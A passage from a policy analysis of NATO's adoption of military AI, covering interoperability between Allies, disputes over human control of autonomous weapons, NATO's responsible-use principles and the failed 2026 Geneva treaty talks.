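NATO has more control over its own commands than over national forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes initiatives to bring AI into operations, education and the development of new capabilities. The Maven Smart System gives NATO's operational headquarters a common tool. This reduces the gap inside the command structure, but national forces still arrive with their own software and data.

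### The gap by 2026

Some European countries have clearly caught up with Europe's early leaders. Analysts who spoke to Desmarais for *Europe's AI defence revolution* (2026) named Germany, France, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as having done the most to integrate AI into their militaries. Germany's place on the list is a marked change from 2019. But the list does not show that smaller Allies have kept up, because three of the four countries are among Europe's largest economies and the fourth, Ukraine, is outside NATO. The larger European Allies may have moved closer to the United States while smaller Allies have fallen further behind them.

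The United States still leads. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. The plan also recommends high-security data centres for defence and intelligence, and a virtual proving ground. European Allies still rely heavily on data infrastructure driven by the United States, and differing national practices make it harder to exchange information, according to the NATO Association of Canada's review of work by NATO's STO. The first recommendation has therefore fared better than the second, at least in the United States.

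No published source measures the gap for all 32 Allies, so this judgement rests on partial evidence. A useful measure would be the number of Allies that can exchange and check each other's AI results in an exercise, which budget comparisons would not show.

Many of the remaining barriers are political or institutional rather than technical. *Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025), by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, attributes the political barriers to conflicting interests and unequal power, and the institutional ones to rigid structures and rules. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* notes that NATO prioritises interoperability, while the EU prioritises technological sovereignty and its own industry. The foundation worries less about competition between the two approaches than about their diverging without anyone managing the process.

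The dispute over standards is one political barrier. At their 2026 summit in Ankara the Allies made commitments on shared digital systems, but left open whose standards and software they would use and on what terms. Washington favours American standards and software across the alliance, according to ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal*, which warns of a new European dependence on the United States. A single American system would be the quickest way to achieve interoperability, but it would leave the other Allies with less control over a system their forces could hardly do without.

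A dispute in the United States showed that depending on a commercial supplier carries its own risk. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

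An Ally that had built its planning software on such a model could come under pressure to replace it because of a dispute in which it had no say. The French army's Berthier model offers some protection against this, but every Ally that follows France's example adds another national model to the alliance and another possible source of the contradictions Lynch described.

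## Ethics, autonomous weapons and arms control

Tonin took law and ethics seriously, but neither of his two main recommendations deals with them. The Assembly's summary of his report lists the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems only as one of the challenges of military AI. It mentions no call for a ban, a treaty, a code of conduct or continued talks between governments.

He was more definite in person. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, he told the committee in June 2019 that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, and that states were still working out what control meant and how to put it into law. In October he said that AI raised legal, moral and ethical questions, which NATO's defence ministries were studying closely. He does not propose any particular agreement in the minutes of the two debates. He seems to have treated human control as essential and left its details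 to the talks already under way.

Belgium's parliament had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, while the US government opposed a new treaty, so a stronger demand might have prevented the unanimous vote.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A committee report to its parliamentary assembly (PACE) asked for much more. It argued that international law already prohibits fully autonomous lethal weapons, and called for new rules on partially autonomous ones. It recommended an eventual international convention, with a non-binding code of conduct to guide the negotiators in the meantime.

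The claim about existing law is open to dispute because no treaty names these weapons. The usual argument is that the laws of war require judgements that machines cannot make, such as whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. That argument would weaken if machines became better at such judgements, but the call for a convention does not depend on that argument. PACE was freer to make the call because the Council of Europe has no armed forces to equip and the United States is not a member.

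### Did autonomous weapons already exist?

Sven Koopmans, a Dutch member, told the committee in June that autonomous killing weapons already existed and that both states and non-state groups had them. He asked whether new rules, agreements or bans were needed. Tonin doubted that such weapons existed but repeated that human control was indispensable. The minutes give no examples from either man.

They may have meant different things. According to an earlier motion in PACE, LAWS are hard to define because the degree of human involvement varies. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a person "off the loop" does neither. Tonin may have meant only machines that nobody could direct or stop.

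Koopmans was closer to the truth under the usual working definition. Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. Its operators choose the area and launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. However, the Harpy is specialised for attacking air defences and is very different from a machine that hunts people in a city. Koopmans's claim about non-state groups is also harder to support.

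Later battlefield evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had selected and killed a person by itself. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that follow a target during the last part of the flight, after the pilot has locked onto it. Because a person still selects the target, these drones do not meet the definition. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely.

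Proof is difficult because the same drone can fly with or without human approval, depending on its software settings, and a video of a strike would look the same either way.

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A 2025 draft covered systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks, a description the Harpy would meet.

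### The consensus on human control

In the June debate, Tonin said the international community agreed that people must keep control of autonomous weapons. In the October debate, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, he said more cautiously that this was probably the one point on which the whole world could agree.

Even the October version was optimistic. The CCW's member states met in Geneva a month later and adopted 11 guiding principles on LAWS. These state that the laws of war apply fully to such weapons and that "human responsibility" for decisions to use them must remain. They also mention "human-machine interaction" and a responsible chain of "human command and control", but do not require human control over each weapon or attack.

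Responsibility is different from control, since a commander may have to answer for a strike that nobody could have stopped once the weapon was in the air. The United States had long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for weapons that attack without a person approving each target.

Tonin's claim was more accurate for Europe. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) found that all European states accepted some limit to autonomy in weapons and seemed to agree that human control was the central issue. They had not yet specified how much control, or what kind, the law should require.

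The vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" helped it spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a network of researchers critical of autonomous weapons, said its "constructive ambiguity" made dialogue easier. It let diplomats avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But Amoroso and Tamburrini added that many substantive questions remained about what would make control meaningful.

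The tank classifier described earlier shows why the word "meaningful" matters. Of the 288 vehicles it marked as tanks, 198 were something else. If an officer had to approve each attack and had ten seconds and a clear picture, she might reject most of the 198. If she had one second and saw only the word "tank", she would probably approve nearly all of them. A person is in the loop in both cases, but she has much control only in the first.

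In June, Pavel Zuna of NATO's research organisation suggested a different test when Agnes Vadai, a Hungarian member, raised the ethics of "killer robots". He said that NATO was still discussing the question, and that one possible condition was that a person controlling the robot would have to be in its immediate vicinity. Proximity alone is a poor test, because a soldier next to a fast machine may have no time to intervene, while a distant operator with a good link and a stop button may have plenty of time.

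A research group at the NATO Science and Technology Organization later studied the problem in much more detail. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, sets out methods for overseeing military AI. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec. Nordic Defence Sector reported that the study found broad consensus on the need for meaningful human control and included a model of how different methods of control interact.

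Assessing several methods of control together is more promising than relying on one test. Designers can limit the kinds of target a weapon accepts, commanders can restrict where and for how long it operates, and operators can keep the ability to abort an attack. Weakness in one method may be tolerable if the others are strong. But the study is technical research and does not commit the Allies to any minimum level of control.

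### Should laws come before the technology?

Fabrizio Ortis, an Italian member, asked in October whether laws were needed before AI was developed. Tonin answered that development was already moving ahead, that there was no higher authority to decide the matter, and that internationally agreed rules were far off.

He was right about new rules, but some law already applied. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states studying or developing a new weapon to check whether it would be lawful. Most Allies are bound by it, and the United States, which is not a party, conducts its own legal reviews. A month after the London debate, the CCW's guiding principles repeated the duty.

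These reviews have limits. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Machine learning makes review harder because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it. A review also compares a weapon with existing law, so it does not cover whether the law should change.

Tonin told the committee that France planned to set up an ethics committee for defence uses of AI. The French armed forces ministry set up its *Comité d'éthique de la défense* in January 2020, with a wider remit than he had described. Its first opinion was on "augmented soldiers", whose physical or mental abilities have been enhanced.

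In April 2021 the committee published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as commanders kept control of them. It also supported further research on autonomy, so that France could defend itself against an enemy willing to use fully autonomous weapons. The plan Tonin mentioned therefore led to a working committee with a fairly clear position. However, the committee only advises the minister, and its position depends on the same disputed line between full and partial autonomy.

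### What if China and Russia ignore the rules?

In London, Jean-Christophe Lagarde, a French member, worried that China, Russia and private individuals would ignore ethics when developing AI. He asked whether it made sense to discuss universal ethical rules, and the minutes record no reply.

One answer is that the Allies need rules for their own forces whatever their opponents do. An army may not attack civilians even if its enemy does. Reliable weapons also protect its own side, since a drone that mistakes lorries for tanks may attack friendly lorries. These are good reasons to test and supervise weapons, but less persuasive reasons to give up a whole class of weapons that an opponent keeps.

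Jamming can cut off a drone that waits for a person's approval, so a state that required approval would lose more drones for the same result than an opponent that did not. Several Allies acted on similar reasoning in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a more hopeful precedent. CCW states agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely, and China, Russia and the United States all joined. But blinding lasers had limited military value, so states gave up little by banning them. Autonomy is more useful and much easier to hide, because inspectors who can count missiles cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval to attack.

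Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by regulating how the weapons are used. A treaty might forbid autonomous attacks on people, or limit the area and time in which a weapon may search for targets. Investigators could sometimes detect violations from the pattern of strikes. Private groups would be harder to restrain because they can build weapons from commercial drones and freely available software. Export controls may still slow their access to better equipment.

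Lagarde was also too quick to group China with Russia. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that the ban might have covered almost nothing. Russia has opposed new law more consistently. Lagarde did not mention that an Ally, the United States, would also resist binding rules.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO chose six voluntary principles in the AI strategy it published in October 2021. They apply to military AI in general, not specifically to weapons.

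| Principle | What it asks of the Allies |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgement and care, and make clear which people are responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems understandable and keep their methods and sources open to review |
| Reliability | Define what each system is for, and test its safety and security for that use |
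| Governability | Allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | Reduce unintended bias in software and data |

Of NATO's six principles, governability comes closest to the human control that Tonin wanted. But its wording is closer to the CCW principles than to his, and NATO did not define "appropriate". An Ally could claim to follow the principle whether it required approval of every target or only the ability to shut a weapon down. The six principles closely resemble five that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which are a more likely model than Tonin's report for a parliamentary committee.

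NATO created a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help turn the principles into practical standards. According to NATO, its revised 2024 strategy added the aim of contributing more to "norms and standards for the responsible use of AI". These steps can improve how the Allies buy and test systems, but they cannot stop an Ally from fielding a weapon that others consider unacceptable.

The full Assembly addressed the responsible use of AI again in November 2024, in Resolution 495. Unlike Tonin's report, the resolution went to a plenary vote, but it could not make the principles binding.

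### The Geneva talks

The CCW talks moved slowly after 2019. In its *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020), Stop Killer Robots complained that the experts had met for only seven days in 2019. Most states that spoke at the November meeting supported work on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that could mean a treaty or something much weaker. Thirty states had already called for a ban.

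In 2023 the member states told the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view.

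The experts finished in September 2026 with a weaker text than many had wanted. American and Russian diplomats heavily revised it in the last 15 hours, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which relays a report based on anonymous sources. They reportedly removed a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. If so, the United States opposed a standard in Geneva much like the reliability principle it had accepted in NATO, probably because the NATO principle is voluntary, while the Geneva text could have become the basis of a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the experts' report left out some of the progress made, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

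By then the Allies were openly divided. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States opposed a timetable for binding rules, as did Russia and Israel, and the United Kingdom did not join the 50. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) describes these positions in a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

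The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a large majority supported a treaty. But a refusal by one of the CCW's 128 parties was enough to block it.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened during the final night. Supporters first gave up their demand for a legally binding protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

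Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of the last hours mostly describes Russian objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again relying on *The Guardian*, also attributes the failure to Russia. The United States had helped to weaken the proposal earlier, but there is less evidence that it would have blocked the final compromise alone.

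States now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

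Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country. It could also bind some Allies and not others. NATO already has experience of this with cluster munitions, and the convention lets countries that have joined it take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons. It could be harder to separate autonomous weapons from the work of Allies that had banned them. If one Ally's drones chose targets using data from a shared NATO system, Allies in the treaty would have to decide whether supplying the data counted as helping with a prohibited attack.
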